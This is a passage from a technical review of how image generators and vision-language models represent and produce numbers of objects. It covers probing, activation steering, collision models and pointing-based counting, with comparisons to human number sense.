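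This test was somewhat biased against the number word, because the grid is introduced at the end of the steps in which number words normally have an effect. The researchers therefore also started SD3.5-M much earlier, from very noisy pictures of 16 to 20 objects. Requests for twelve reduced the number of objects in 98% of cases, but requests for twenty-five increased it in only 18%. The resulting pictures had an average of 8.3 and 10.6 objects, respectively, so both requests mostly led to fewer objects.

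Pictures made with the grid method scored lower than ordinary pictures on an automatic measure of quality, and some objects merged into a scene, as when a grid of wardrobes became a closet.

These experiments show that SD3.5-M can often draw twenty separate pitchers when a program has already set where each one goes, but not that the model represents the number twenty. The program did the counting when it built the grid, and the model may have just turned each blurry patch into a pitcher. Similarly, the Pirahã participants who laid one object beside each spool of thread produced the right number without needing to know the total.

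### What happens when a researcher turns up "seven"?

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) looked for representations of number inside FLUX.1-schnell, a faster relative of FLUX.1-dev that needs only four steps. They trained substitutes for some of its layers that split the layers' activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature might respond to the word "three" or to red areas of a picture. Researchers can then trace which features influence one another, and strengthen or weaken a feature to test what it does.

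One feature on the picture side responded about five times as strongly to "five apples" as to "one apple", but about equally to "five apples" and "three apples". It seems to respond to the presence of several objects rather than to their exact number. On the text side, "one apple" activated features for "one" and "single", while "three apples" mainly activated features for "three". "Five apples" activated features for every number from two to eight, as well as for "several".

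Mazur and colleagues then took prompts that asked for five objects and strengthened the features for one numeral at a time, multiplying their activity by 30. They used 16 prompts with five starting noises each.

| Numeral strengthened | Average number drawn |
|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Requesting a larger number always produced more objects on average, but the average never matched the number requested. Strengthening "five" moved the average further from five. Mazur and colleagues concluded that the model represents which numbers are larger but lacks precise values for them.

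The averages also fit a simpler explanation, that the model followed the numeral fairly closely and added about one object, because each average is between 1.0 and 1.5 objects above the numeral. Strengthening a feature thirtyfold is far from normal operation and could cause such an excess. To show that the values themselves are blurred, one would need the spread of the individual counts, not just their average. Only one person counted these pictures, although a vision-language model's averages were within 0.4 objects of that person's.

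The numeral experiment covers only small numbers in one model, and the features came from an exploratory search, but its results agree with Yue and Vance's on timing. Early in generation, most of the influence that Mazur and colleagues traced to picture features came from the text, and by the last step almost none did. Suppressing the features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of pictures, while suppressing them in the last two steps removed it from none.

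### Does this resemble the approximate number system?

When people estimate, they get the order of two numbers right more reliably than the exact values. A model that draws more objects for "twenty-five" than for "twelve", but rarely draws exactly the requested number, resembles the approximate number system (ANS) in this respect. The resemblance is weak because any imprecise link between number words and quantities would produce the same pattern.

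The models are also much less precise than people. The formula for the loose estimator gives an adult with a Weber fraction of 0.15 an order of about 0.93 for requests between 12 and 25. Qwen-Image, the best of the five models, has an order of 0.78, and the upper end of its interval is 0.90.

Average responses are a better test than order, because in the ANS they grow in proportion to the number. FLUX.2 klein comes close to this for requests of 12, 16, 20 and 25, with medians of 12, 15, 19 and 20, but its median then falls to 9 for a request of 30, which would not happen with a person estimating. Qwen-Image's medians for the same first four requests are 12, 12, 15.5 and 16, so they grow by only a third while the request more than doubles.

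Qwen-Image is also exactly right more often than a loose estimator would be. It drew the requested number in 63% of pictures for twelve and 25% for sixteen. Ten of its 17 exact pictures between 12 and 30 were complete grids. A preference for familiar arrangements could explain these successes, but estimation doesn't. Parti's three-by-three grids similarly made nine unusually easy.

The blur between numbers also appears in a different place in FLUX.1-schnell than in humans. Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues found blur in human neurons tuned to dots but not in those tuned to numerals, whereas in FLUX.1-schnell the word "five" activates features for neighbouring numbers. A model that learns from text might mix number words because they appear in similar sentences, without having a human-like sense of quantity.

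When asked for more than ten objects, SD3.5-M is less like an adult estimating than like a two-knower (a child who understands only "one" and "two") asked for five lemons. The parallel is limited because SD3.5-M still tends to draw more objects for larger requests up to eight.

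## Do vision-language models hold the right count when they state the wrong one?

Several research groups argue that when a vision-language model (VLM) miscounts the objects in a picture, the cause is often a readout failure, meaning that the model holds the right count but states the wrong one. Their main evidence is that probes can recover the true count from the model's activations. But a probe can recover a count that the model never computed. The researchers may themselves have added up the objects when they built the probe, or the number of objects may have correlated with something simpler in the pictures, such as the objects' total area.

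### Probes that beat the model

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, studied four small VLMs: InternVL2 with roughly 1 and 4 billion parameters, and Qwen3-VL with 2 and 8 billion. They drew 4,680 pictures of one to nine circles, squares and triangles on a white background, in four sets where the objects in a picture shared a shape, a colour, both or neither. They also used photographs of up to nine objects from the CountBench benchmark.

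Each probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. One probe predicted the true count, another predicted the count the model would state, and a third predicted whether the answer would be wrong. All but the simplest type of probe for the true count had F1 scores above 80%, and close to 100% on the largest model. The simplest type, which has to place all nine numbers in order along a single line, did badly. F1 is close to ordinary accuracy here because all the counts were equally common.

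The smallest model, InternVL2-1B, answered correctly for only 24% to 30% of the drawn pictures. If a probe is right on 80% of pictures and the model on 26%, the probe is right and the model wrong on at least 54% of pictures. Since the model is wrong on 74%, the probe would recover the true count for at least seven in ten of the model's mistakes.

The error probe scored above 90% on InternVL2-1B, but the model is wrong about three-quarters of the time. If the F1 score is for errors alone, a detector that flagged every picture would already score about 0.85. A detector could also do well by detecting that a picture contains many objects, since models make more mistakes on such pictures. El-Shangiti and colleagues suspect that the error probes they trained on the vision encoder do this.

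El-Shangiti and colleagues also compared the directions in activation space that the probes for the true and stated counts rely on. For the more flexible probes, these directions overlapped little. They infer that the part of the activation that carries the true count is only weakly connected to the part that drives the answer. But flexible probes can make the same predictions with quite different weights, so the low overlap would be easier to interpret if compared with the overlap between two probes trained on the same counts from different random starts.

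### Pushing the model toward the right answer

To test whether the probe's directions affect the answer, El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the activation while InternVL2-1B was running:

new activation = activation + α × r × d

The direction d is the probe's weights for the true count minus its weights for the count the model stated, scaled to length 1. The factor r is the typical size of the values in the activation, and α sets the strength of the push.

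Pushes along the probe's directions raised accuracy from about 27% to a peak near 46% on pictures with varied shapes and colours, and by 6 to 8 percentage points on two of the other sets. Pushes in random directions left accuracy about the same or lowered it, so the probe's directions influence what the model writes.

The formula contains the true count, so an experimenter who uses it to push a model toward the right answer can raise the model's accuracy even if the model had no count of its own. A comparison with random directions doesn't rule this out, because few of them correspond to any number. A closer control would push the model toward a wrong count. If the model gave that count just as readily, the experiment would show only that pushing a model toward a number makes it state that number.

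The pushes were also large. The experimenters tried α from 5 to 65, and if an activation has 900 values, setting α to 30 adds a vector as long as the activation. Even with the right answer supplied, InternVL2-1B was wrong more than half the time.

### Asking again

El-Shangiti and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't supply the answer. When an error detector flagged a picture, they showed the model its earlier answer, said it was definitely wrong, and asked for the correct count. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average and by 15.6 in the best case. The table gives the results for pictures with varied shapes and colours. The last column shows the share of correctly flagged mistakes that the model then fixed. This share varied a little with the type of detector.

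| Model | First answer correct | After asking again about flagged pictures | After asking again about every picture | Flagged mistakes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 26.5% | 31.8% | 23.5% | 8–10% |
| InternVL2-4B | 34.6% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 26–28% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.5% | 4–6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3% | 83.8% | 84.3% | 25–31% |

The detector contributed little to the largest gain, 15.6 points for InternVL2-4B. Asking the model again about every picture worked just as well, and asking again about as many randomly chosen pictures as the detector selected produced a gain of 11.1 points.

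Most flagged mistakes also remained uncorrected. A model that replaced its wrong answer with another number from one to nine at random would be right 12.5% of the time. Across the four sets of drawings, InternVL2-1B corrected 8% to 17% of its flagged mistakes and Qwen3-VL-2B corrected 4% to 15%, so neither was clearly better than random guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25% to 61%. This is the strongest evidence among the four models of a correct count that the model can use when challenged, although it may simply have counted better the second time.

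### A model that fails at exactly fifty

Pang and colleagues built a tiny VLM to control everything it learned. Its task was to count the black stones on a 19-by-19 Go board and ignore the white ones. They first trained its language decoder to count up to 99 letters in a string of text. They then trained the whole model on boards with at most 49 black stones while continuing the text training.

The model counted up to 49 stones perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 0% at 50, although it still counted letters perfectly up to 99. Its wrong answers clustered at 49 and at small numbers such as 5 and 6 rather than around the true number, and sometimes it wrote nothing.

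Pang and colleagues then trained a probe to decide, from the vector for a single board position, whether that position held a black stone. They ran it on all 361 positions and added up the results:

recovered count = number of positions where the probe detects a black stone

The probe recovered the right count for boards with up to 120 stones, even though it was trained on boards with at most 49. Pang and colleagues concluded that the encoder represents the quantity and that the failure comes later, when the model has to attach a number word to it.

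But the experimenters, not the model, added up the stones. Each stone exactly filled one image patch, so the probe only had to distinguish a black stone from a white one or an empty point. This is no harder with 120 stones on the board than with 20, and a program could do it from the raw pixels. The probe shows that the encoder keeps the stones separate, like a set of object files, but not that any state varies with the total.

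Hiding stones from the decoder gave more direct evidence that the model uses these vectors. When Pang and colleagues masked one to four of the stones that the probe had found, the model's answer almost always fell by exactly the number masked. But they tested this only on boards with up to 49 stones, where the model already counts correctly.

They also probed the decoder and recovered counts of 50 to 99 with 100% accuracy from every layer. They had trained these probes, too, only on boards with up to 49 stones. A probe that had learned the labels 0 to 49 could not output "75", so these probes must also detect single stones, which the researchers then add up.

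A comparison task answers the objection better. The model received a board and a string of letters, and had to say whether the board had as many black stones as the string had letters of a certain kind. No single patch contains the answer, so the model has to combine information about the stones in some way. It learned the task on boards with up to 49 stones, but it was still right more than 70% of the time on boards with 50 to 99, where chance is 50%. With 100 or more stones, it did no better than chance.

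The toy model can therefore form some quantity that it can't name. The precision we can infer from its score depends on how much the two counts in each unequal pair differed. At around 75 stones, an estimator with an adult's Weber fraction of 0.15 would also score about 70% if those counts differed by 25. The model also needed separate training to compare, so its success is only indirect evidence of what it represents when it counts.

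Pang and colleagues propose that the model has unconnected representations of number for pictures and for text. As evidence, they report that in 74% of cases, the model needed entirely different attention heads (components that move information between tokens) to count stones and to count letters. But the model's decoder has only four heads, so if each task depended on one head picked at random, the two heads would differ 75% of the time.

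To check a full-sized model, Pang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B 6-by-6 boards with up to 20 black stones. Its accuracy dropped sharply above five stones and was close to chance above eight, though it counted letters much better. The summed stone probe was off by less than 0.1 stones on average, and probes stayed above 99% accurate through the first 40 layers of the decoder. They ran the comparison task only on the toy model, so they have evidence that Qwen3-VL-32B represents separate stones, but not that it represents a total.

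The drop after five stones is probably not a general limit of Qwen3-VL, since the much smaller 8-billion-parameter version was right on 67% to 92% of El-Shangiti and colleagues' drawings of up to nine objects. The white stones may have made the boards harder. In experiments by Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, adding shapes that the model should not count lowered accuracy by an average of 14 to 23 points, depending on how closely those shapes resembled the targets.

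### Number, or the area of the dots?

In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) made 10,800 pictures, each with 1 to 100 items, and asked seven VLMs to choose the count from a list of 12 numbers. Overall accuracy ranged from 16% for InternVL3-1B to 84% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The four best models averaged 95% for 1 to 4 items, 86% for 5 to 20, and 52% for more than 20.

For large sets, these figures don't measure exact counting, because the numbers on the list (18, 29, 46, 74 and 100) are far apart. A person with a Weber fraction of 0.15 who glanced at 29 items would choose the right number almost nine times out of ten.

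Fu and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each layer. They could decode number early in the vision encoder, in weak models as well as strong ones, and concluded that the differences between models arise mainly in the language part. But they trained the probes only on dots of a fixed size, so the total area of the dots grew with their number. They also averaged the vectors of all the patches before giving them to the probe. If each dot covers k of the picture's T patches, the average for n dots is roughly

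average = background + n × (k/T) × (dot − background)

where "background" and "dot" stand for the typical vectors of an empty patch and a covered one. This average changes steadily with n even if the encoder never combines information from different patches. Averaging here does the same work as adding up the stones did for Pang and colleagues. The formula also gives the same result for twice as many dots as for dots that each cover twice as many patches, so the probe may well have read area.

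Some encoders also have a summary token, which contains only information the network has gathered from the patches. Number could not be decoded from this token at first, but it could be in deeper layers. This is better evidence that the encoder combines information across the picture, although that information could still be about area rather than number.

Fu and colleagues tested the models' answers, but not the probes, on a set of benchmark pictures in which total area stays constant. The four best models were right on 79% of these pictures and 78% of the ordinary ones, so their answers evidently don't just follow total area. Testing the probes on the same pictures would show whether that is also true of the encoder.

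Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counting Circuits* that a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy on simple synthetic pictures before the VLM has processed them at all. To deal with the averaging problem, they averaged only the tokens that cover objects, not the background. If all the dots look alike, this average should be about the same for three dots as for seven, unless the model has added information about the total to the dots' tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the accuracy of a probe on this average started low and rose steeply between layers 15 and 23 of the decoder.

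An intervention on the same model gave matching results. Che and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of dots, such as three and five, and copied activations from one run into the other. Before layer 15, copying the image tokens' activations usually changed the answer to the other picture's number. After that, the image tokens had less effect and the last token of the prompt had more, peaking at layer 23. By then, the model had gathered into that last token a quantity that determined the answer. This shows how the model arrives at its answers, but not that the quantity is correct when the answer is wrong.

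### Networks that nobody trained to count

It is not surprising that a vision encoder represents number, because even networks that were never trained on number do. In 2012, Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi trained a network on 51,200 pictures of up to 32 objects. The network only had to reconstruct the pictures, but some of its units came to respond to the number of objects and others to their size, according to the review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* explains that the network received no labels or rewards and learned only by finding features that describe its input.

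Those number units responded steadily more (or less) as the number of objects grew. In 2019, Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder found that a network trained only to classify objects in photographs had units that each responded most strongly to a particular number, like the neurons in people and monkeys. *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues, 2020) gave networks and people the same comparison task, and the networks closely reproduced human performance. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2023) also reports a number sense that networks and people share.

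Units tuned to number can arise without training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, scrambled the weights of AlexNet, an image classifier, and found units tuned to numbers of dots between 1 and 30. Gwangsu Kim and the same group published the full study in 2021. That year, *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reported that units in an untrained network were more variable than those in a trained one and mostly preferred numbers at the extremes of the range. Such units may therefore signal little more than "few" or "many".

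If a network with scrambled weights has number-tuned units, a successful probe is weak evidence that a VLM has learned to represent number. Such a network also hasn't learned which symbol goes with which quantity. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* took a network trained only to recognise objects and trained it to match quantities with number symbols. One aim was to find out how much the number neurons that emerged before this training matter for the number sense that develops afterwards.

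### Retraining only the last step

The best evidence for a readout failure comes from Alghisi and colleagues, who changed only the readout. They gave seven VLMs pictures of one to nine coloured shapes on a grid. The five models that generate text answered correctly 61% of the time on average. A linear probe on the activation from which these models compute their answer was almost perfect. The probe read a single activation, so the researchers did not get the count by adding across several.

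The probe's score may still be too high. Each arrangement appeared in 24 versions, with different shapes and colours. If versions of the same arrangement ended up in both the training and test data, the score could partly reflect recognition of arrangements rather than number.

Alghisi and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activation into a probability for each possible token. They left the rest of the model unchanged, so any improvement had to come from information already in that activation. They trained the layer on white shapes and coloured plus signs in new positions, and tested it on the original pictures. Average accuracy rose from 61% to 78%, which removed about 44% of the mistakes. A layer that relied on area alone would not transfer well between these pictures, because a plus sign and a square of the same width cover different areas.

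On photographs, retraining the output layer raised accuracy by only 4.5 points, from about 58% to 62%, which removed about a tenth of the mistakes. Some biases remained. For example, the models still did unusually well on pictures with nine shapes, and Alghisi and colleagues attribute this to a problem deeper in the model.

### Can the vision encoder lose the count?

The drawn pictures in these studies were easy for a vision encoder to represent. The objects didn't overlap, Pang and colleagues fitted each stone to one token, and Che and colleagues placed each dot in the middle of its own square. In a photograph, two apples far from the camera may share a token, and that token's vector may not record that there are two. Working out which patches belong to the same object, known as the binding problem, is also harder in a photograph.

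There is little direct evidence that encoders lose the count. Alghisi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shengbang Tong and others, who looked for clearly different pictures that the encoder CLIP gives similar vectors. Many VLMs answered questions about these pictures wrongly. The study shows that an encoder can discard visible differences, but not how often it discards the number of objects.

Alghisi and colleagues also tested whether shapes are harder to count when they are close together, as they might be if the encoder merged neighbouring shapes. Most of the models did better with clustered shapes than with scattered ones, but PaliGemma 2 fell from 78% on scattered shapes to 60% on clustered ones.

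In El-Shangiti and colleagues' experiments, the true count became harder to decode after the middle layers of the vision encoder in Qwen3-VL, but not in InternVL2. This may do little harm, because Qwen3-VL also feeds features from several encoder layers directly into its decoder.

A model can also represent a count only approximately. When Che and colleagues mapped the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two dimensions, pictures with one to four dots formed separate clusters, while those with more dots increasingly overlapped. Such maps can distort distances, but the model's answers are also consistent with approximate counts. It gave the exact number of dots 76% of the time and was within one 96% of the time. If the model represents seven dots as "six or seven" and writes "six", its answer matches the representation reasonably well, and the error comes from the representation.

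### Which mistakes are readout failures?

The evidence that models hold the right count when they state the wrong one is strongest for open models with up to about 10 billion parameters, shown one to nine clearly separate shapes. Retrained output layers suggest that readout failures account for about two-fifths of the mistakes in this setting. The true share could be higher, since a layer trained on more varied pictures might recover more correct counts. For photographs with similar numbers of objects, the same method suggests a share of only about a tenth.

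Above nine objects, the evidence is much weaker. Qwen3-VL-32B keeps up to 20 stones separate, but it may never add them up. The toy model does seem to represent quantities between 50 and 99 without a number word, but this is because its training never paired a board with a number above 49. In Fu and colleagues' weakest models, number becomes harder to decode in the last layers of the decoder, so the quantity may already be missing before the model names it. The question is open for closed commercial models because outsiders cannot probe their activations.

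A stronger test would train a probe to read the count from a single activation, using pictures with objects of varying size. It would then score the probe only on pictures the model miscounts. If the probe still gave the right count, researchers could copy that activation into the model's run on another picture and see which number the model writes.

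## Does exact number require tracking each object or counting step by step?

People who estimate a large set at a glance are rarely exactly right. To be reliably exact, they can keep a separate record of each object, called an object file, for up to three or four objects, or count larger sets by visiting every object once. For models, research on object files therefore suggests the hypothesis that any system that gets large numbers exactly right must either keep a separate record of each object or step through the objects one by one.

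Tracking with a separate record for each object fails when two objects share a record or when there are more objects than records. Step-by-step counting goes wrong if the counter skips an object, visits it twice or stops at the wrong moment. Scattered objects test these methods better than a regular arrangement does, because anyone who sees five rows of six can multiply instead.

### Keeping objects apart

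A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle. A system that uses the same activations to represent every object's colour and shape needs a way to record which features belong together. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. People who have too little time to attend to objects one by one sometimes report a red circle that wasn't there. Identical objects, such as seven matching apples, are even harder to keep apart because they differ only in position.

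Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, proposed that the binding problem explains why vision-language models (VLMs) and image generators miscount. They first had four VLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, search for a target among 4 to 50 other shapes. The models always found a green circle among red ones. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy fell substantially as more were added. People also find the second search harder, and do it by checking objects in turn.

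The same VLMs then counted sets of 1 to 20 objects. Their accuracy was very high for up to five objects and dropped sharply from six onward. Four image generators showed a similar drop. The VLMs did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues inferred that objects with different features interfere less with one another.

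That last result may have another explanation, because the prompts required the VLMs to describe each object before giving the total. A list that begins "a red star, a red star" doesn't show which objects the model has already covered, as "a red star, a blue heart" would, so the VLMs may have lost their place. The prompts also weaken the comparison with people who have to answer quickly, because the models could go through the objects in words.

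Later research has looked for the mechanism inside open models. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, showed Qwen2-VL-7B a picture of six objects and a caption that described five of them, and had the model describe the sixth. The middle layers represented the sixth object's position, and later layers represented its colour and shape. In a related task with four objects, when the researchers swapped the internal position codes of two objects in the later layers, the model named the colour of the other object almost every time.

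These position codes are somewhat like object files, because both pick out an object without describing it. But an object file follows an object as it moves, while a position code belongs to a place in the picture, so two small apples in the same place might share a code.

In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much information a vision encoder encodes about which colours go with which shapes. Each picture contained 18 of 64 possible combinations. The encoder's single summary token held about 49% of this information, while the full set of patch tokens held about 92%. A VLM's decoder usually receives the full set, so most of the information is available to it, although the probes can't show that the decoder uses it. The measure covers only whether a combination, such as a red square, is present, so it doesn't show whether the encoder keeps seven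 identical red squares apart.

### When objects compete for places

An image generator has to keep objects apart as it creates them. NumBench, which Wadhwa and colleagues published in August 2026, tests this with 640,000 prompts covering 1,600 kinds of object and every number from 1 to 100. The researchers evaluated nine systems: five commercial services, the open models SDXL and FLUX.2 dev, and two methods for controlling the number or position of objects. They tested the commercial services on a balanced sample of 3,200 prompts.

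Three object detectors counted the objects, and each picture's score depended on the size of the error:

score = 1 − |objects counted − objects requested| ÷ objects requested

Scores can't go below zero, and an uncertain detection adds only a fraction of an object to the count. On prompts for one kind of object, the best of the four systems that ran every prompt scored 0.69 for requests of up to 25 objects and 0.13 for requests of 76 to 100. No commercial service scored above 0.16 in the highest range.

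Those low scores are rough measurements. Three people who counted the same pictures agreed well for requests of up to 25 objects but poorly for requests above 75, where their counts also matched the detectors' much less closely. Half of the prompts requested flaws such as blurring, cropping or overlap, which make objects harder to count.

Pictures averaged 0.45 when the prompt asked for a grid, 0.31 when it asked for a natural scene, and 0.32 when it asked for a random arrangement. Wadhwa and colleagues explain the difference with a collision model, in which n objects fall at random into M places and objects that share a place merge into one.

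The model's prediction takes only a few steps to derive. One object misses a particular place with probability 1 − 1/M. All n objects miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, so the place is filled with probability 1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ. Adding this up over all M places gives

average number of filled places = M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ]

If 50 objects are placed at random among 100 places, each place stays empty with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so about 39.5 places are filled on average. More than ten objects are therefore lost on average, even though there are twice as many places as objects. The simpler formula n(n − 1)/2M gives a loss of 12.3, which is too high because it counts colliding pairs. For example, three objects in one place make three pairs, but only two objects are lost.

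The model also allows for coordination. Suppose each object goes to a free place with probability λ and otherwise falls at random. With q = 1 − λ, the average becomes

average number of filled places = (M/q) × [1 − (1 − q/M)ⁿ]

In the model, if i objects already have separate places, the next one avoids them with probability 1 − q × i/M. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all the objects stay separate, shown in the last column below. The table again uses 100 places and 50 objects.

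| Chance that an object seeks a free place (λ) | Average number visible | Chance that all 50 are visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5 | About 3 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 44.3 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 48.8 | 29% |
| 1 | 50 | 100% |

When nine in ten objects are placed in free spots, the picture ends up only about one object short on average, but its count is still wrong 71% of the time. In this model, a generator can reliably produce exact large numbers only if it positions nearly every object in relation to all the others. That supports the first half of the hypothesis, although the model is built on the assumption that objects need separate places.

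Collisions can't fully explain the errors, because generators often draw extra objects. The collision model also predicts that a larger request never produces fewer objects on average. But if all of SDXL's errors were missing objects, its scores would imply about 14 objects for requests from 51 to 75 and only about 7 for requests from 76 to 100. Some of this drop could come from detectors missing small objects, but people also counted fewer objects in FLUX.2 klein's pictures for "thirty" than for "twenty-five".

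Grids may also have an advantage for other reasons, since objects in a grid may be easier to detect and usually have simpler backgrounds. Describing rows and columns in the prompt barely helped SD3.5-M, so not every generator benefits.

NumBench also isn't a good guide to OpenAI's current image generators, because its OpenAI pictures were generated in January and February 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3.

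### Giving each object its own place

If objects get lost because they share places, assigning each one a place should help. CountGen, which Binyamin, Tewel and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Make It Count*, does this with SDXL. The researchers looked for activations that distinguish one cat from another, and found them in one layer about halfway through generation. CountGen then works in four steps:

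1. SDXL runs to the halfway point, and CountGen uses the activations to find which parts of the picture belong to cats.
2. A clustering program groups those parts into individual cats and counts the groups.
3. If there are too many, CountGen removes the smallest. If there are too few, a separate network adds one at a time in a suitable position.
4. CountGen generates the picture again, adjusting the process so that cats appear in the assigned areas and nowhere else.

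Binyamin and colleagues trained the network that adds objects on about 10,000 pairs of SDXL layouts. Both layouts in a pair came from the same starting noise, and the second had one more object than the first.

On 200 prompts asking for two to ten objects, CountGen drew the right number 54% of the time by human count, compared with 26% for SDXL alone and 38% for DALL-E 3. It took about 36 seconds per picture instead of 8, and the network that adds objects can't go beyond ten.

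SDXL therefore seems to form separate records of objects without using them to reach the requested number, and the clustering program does the counting. Timing may be part of the problem, because Yue and Vance found that words for small numbers affect SDXL's count only in the first steps, well before the activations clearly separate the objects. The number word may have little influence left by the time the activations could be used to count the cats.

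Naming each object separately does not solve the counting problem. When Binyamin and colleagues replaced "three cats" with "a cat and a cat and a cat", SDXL's accuracy fell to 18%. GPT-Image-2 drew eight separately described objects correctly, but those objects were all different and each had a stated position.

Other methods give the generator a box for each object, drawn by a user or proposed by a language model. One such method, Bounded Attention, restricts the flow of information between objects to keep each one in its own box. When Binyamin and colleagues gave it the right number of boxes, placed at random without overlap, it drew the right number of objects only 30% of the time. Accuracy was about 12 to 14 points higher with CountGen's layouts.

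Giving each object a separate place is therefore not enough, because the generator may put two objects in one box, leave a box empty or draw extra objects elsewhere. *Benchmarking Layout-Guided Diffusion Models through Unified Semantic-Spatial Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that all the models it covers became less accurate as the number of objects grew, and that most of their errors came from not following the layout.

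Some newer methods follow boxes better. Yue and Vance gave two layout models a grid of boxes for requests for 12 to 30 objects. GLIGEN drew exactly the right number in 46% of pictures and InstanceAssemble in 68%, compared with 4% for SD3.5-M from the prompt alone. The generators differ, so the boxes may not account for the whole difference, but SD3.5-M itself also improved greatly when started from a noisy grid.

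### Visiting each object once

A VLM can step through objects by writing something about each one before it answers. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) reports that VLMs do worst on the visual tasks that take people longest, which often require going through a scene bit by bit. It concludes that VLMs have a fundamental limitation rather than a superficial gap in training.

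Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found that training can help models count. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to state the total directly and another to write each object's coordinates first, both on pictures with at most ten objects. On pictures with 11 to 15 objects, the copy that wrote coordinates generalised well, while the accuracy of the direct copy fell to 0%.

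That contrast may exaggerate how much pointing helps perception. The direct copy's training answers never went above ten, so it may have perceived larger numbers without learning to output them. The pointing copy numbered its coordinates, so it could continue from the tenth object to the eleventh and take the last label as the total, as children learn to do when they count.

Pointing also changes what happens inside a model. In Molmo-7B, a VLM trained to point, attention settles on one object at a time as the model writes the coordinates. Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for an object later in the sequence. The model then wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When they used an earlier object's pattern instead, the model did not restart from that point, so it apparently keeps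 some record of how far it has got.

In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose VLMs, without extra training, count better when they can point. The model has to find the objects itself and give their coordinates. A simple program then draws a numbered tag at each point. The model sees the tagged picture and can add tags before it answers.

The researchers compared the tags with the objects' true positions. A tag can land on an untagged object, on an object that already has a tag, or on nothing, and an object can go untagged. These outcomes show where the model breaks Gelman and Gallistel's one-to-one principle. Comparing the answer with the number of tags tests the cardinal principle, and having the model work in opposite directions tests order irrelevance. The program supplies the numbers in sequence, so the experiment can't test stable order.

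Jia and colleagues also measured how far each of nine models could count dots when told to reply with only a number. A model's exact range is the largest number of dots up to which its smoothed accuracy stays at or above 80%. The accuracy columns below cover 50 pictures with up to 60 dots. Pointing error is the typical distance between a tag and its object, in thousandths of the picture's shorter side.

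| Model | Exact range (95% interval) | Correct, number only | Correct, with tags | Pointing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 (100–200) | 100% | 94% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 (50–200) | 96% | 96% | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 (6–50) | 72% | 62% | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 (4–9) | 36% | 50% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 (3–12) | 48% | 18% | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 (6–9) | 48% | 36% | 8.7 |
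| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 (6–7) | 52% | 38% | 11.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 (6–15) | 54% | 28% | 29.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 (3–20) | 66% | 50% | 34.1 |

The ranges run from 3 to 150 dots, but the 3 for Grok 4.20 is probably too low. That model got more pictures right than any model with a range of 6 or 7, and a few mistakes on small sets can greatly shorten the range.

Tags clearly improved accuracy on the dots only for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, they clearly helped only Qwen3-VL-32B, whose accuracy rose from 66% to 79%. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, they didn't reliably help any model.

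Poor pointing explains some of these results. GPT-5 mini's typical pointing error was about 31 pixels in a picture 768 pixels wide, where most dots had a radius of 14 pixels. It also often gave an answer that differed from its number of tags. When models departed from their tags, the new answer was closer to the truth 83% of the time, so many of these departures were sensible corrections, even though they look like failures of the cardinal principle.

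In crowded scenes, models that point well fail mostly by leaving objects out. For every 100 objects in the larger photographs, Flash-Lite missed about 38 and tagged about 4 twice. Children who lose their place while counting also tend to skip objects more often than they count them twice.

Flash-Lite rarely went back to add tags, much as many subset-knowers leave a wrong set unchanged after counting it. Telling it to check its work made it slightly less accurate. With that instruction, its answer exceeded its number of tags 13% of the time, compared with 6% without the instruction, and only 17% of those higher answers were right.

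The direction of counting affected Flash-Lite too. When it tagged the same dots in opposite directions, its two answers matched for 44% of pictures, compared with 65% when it used the same direction twice. Reversing the direction had almost no effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

To test whether the tags determine the answer, the researchers secretly removed one correct tag during the task. Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it 84% of the time, and its final answer usually equalled the number of tags in the picture. However, when the researchers allowed only one new tag per turn, the same model left 68% of the dots untagged and still answered well, so it can evidently use the tags but doesn't need them.

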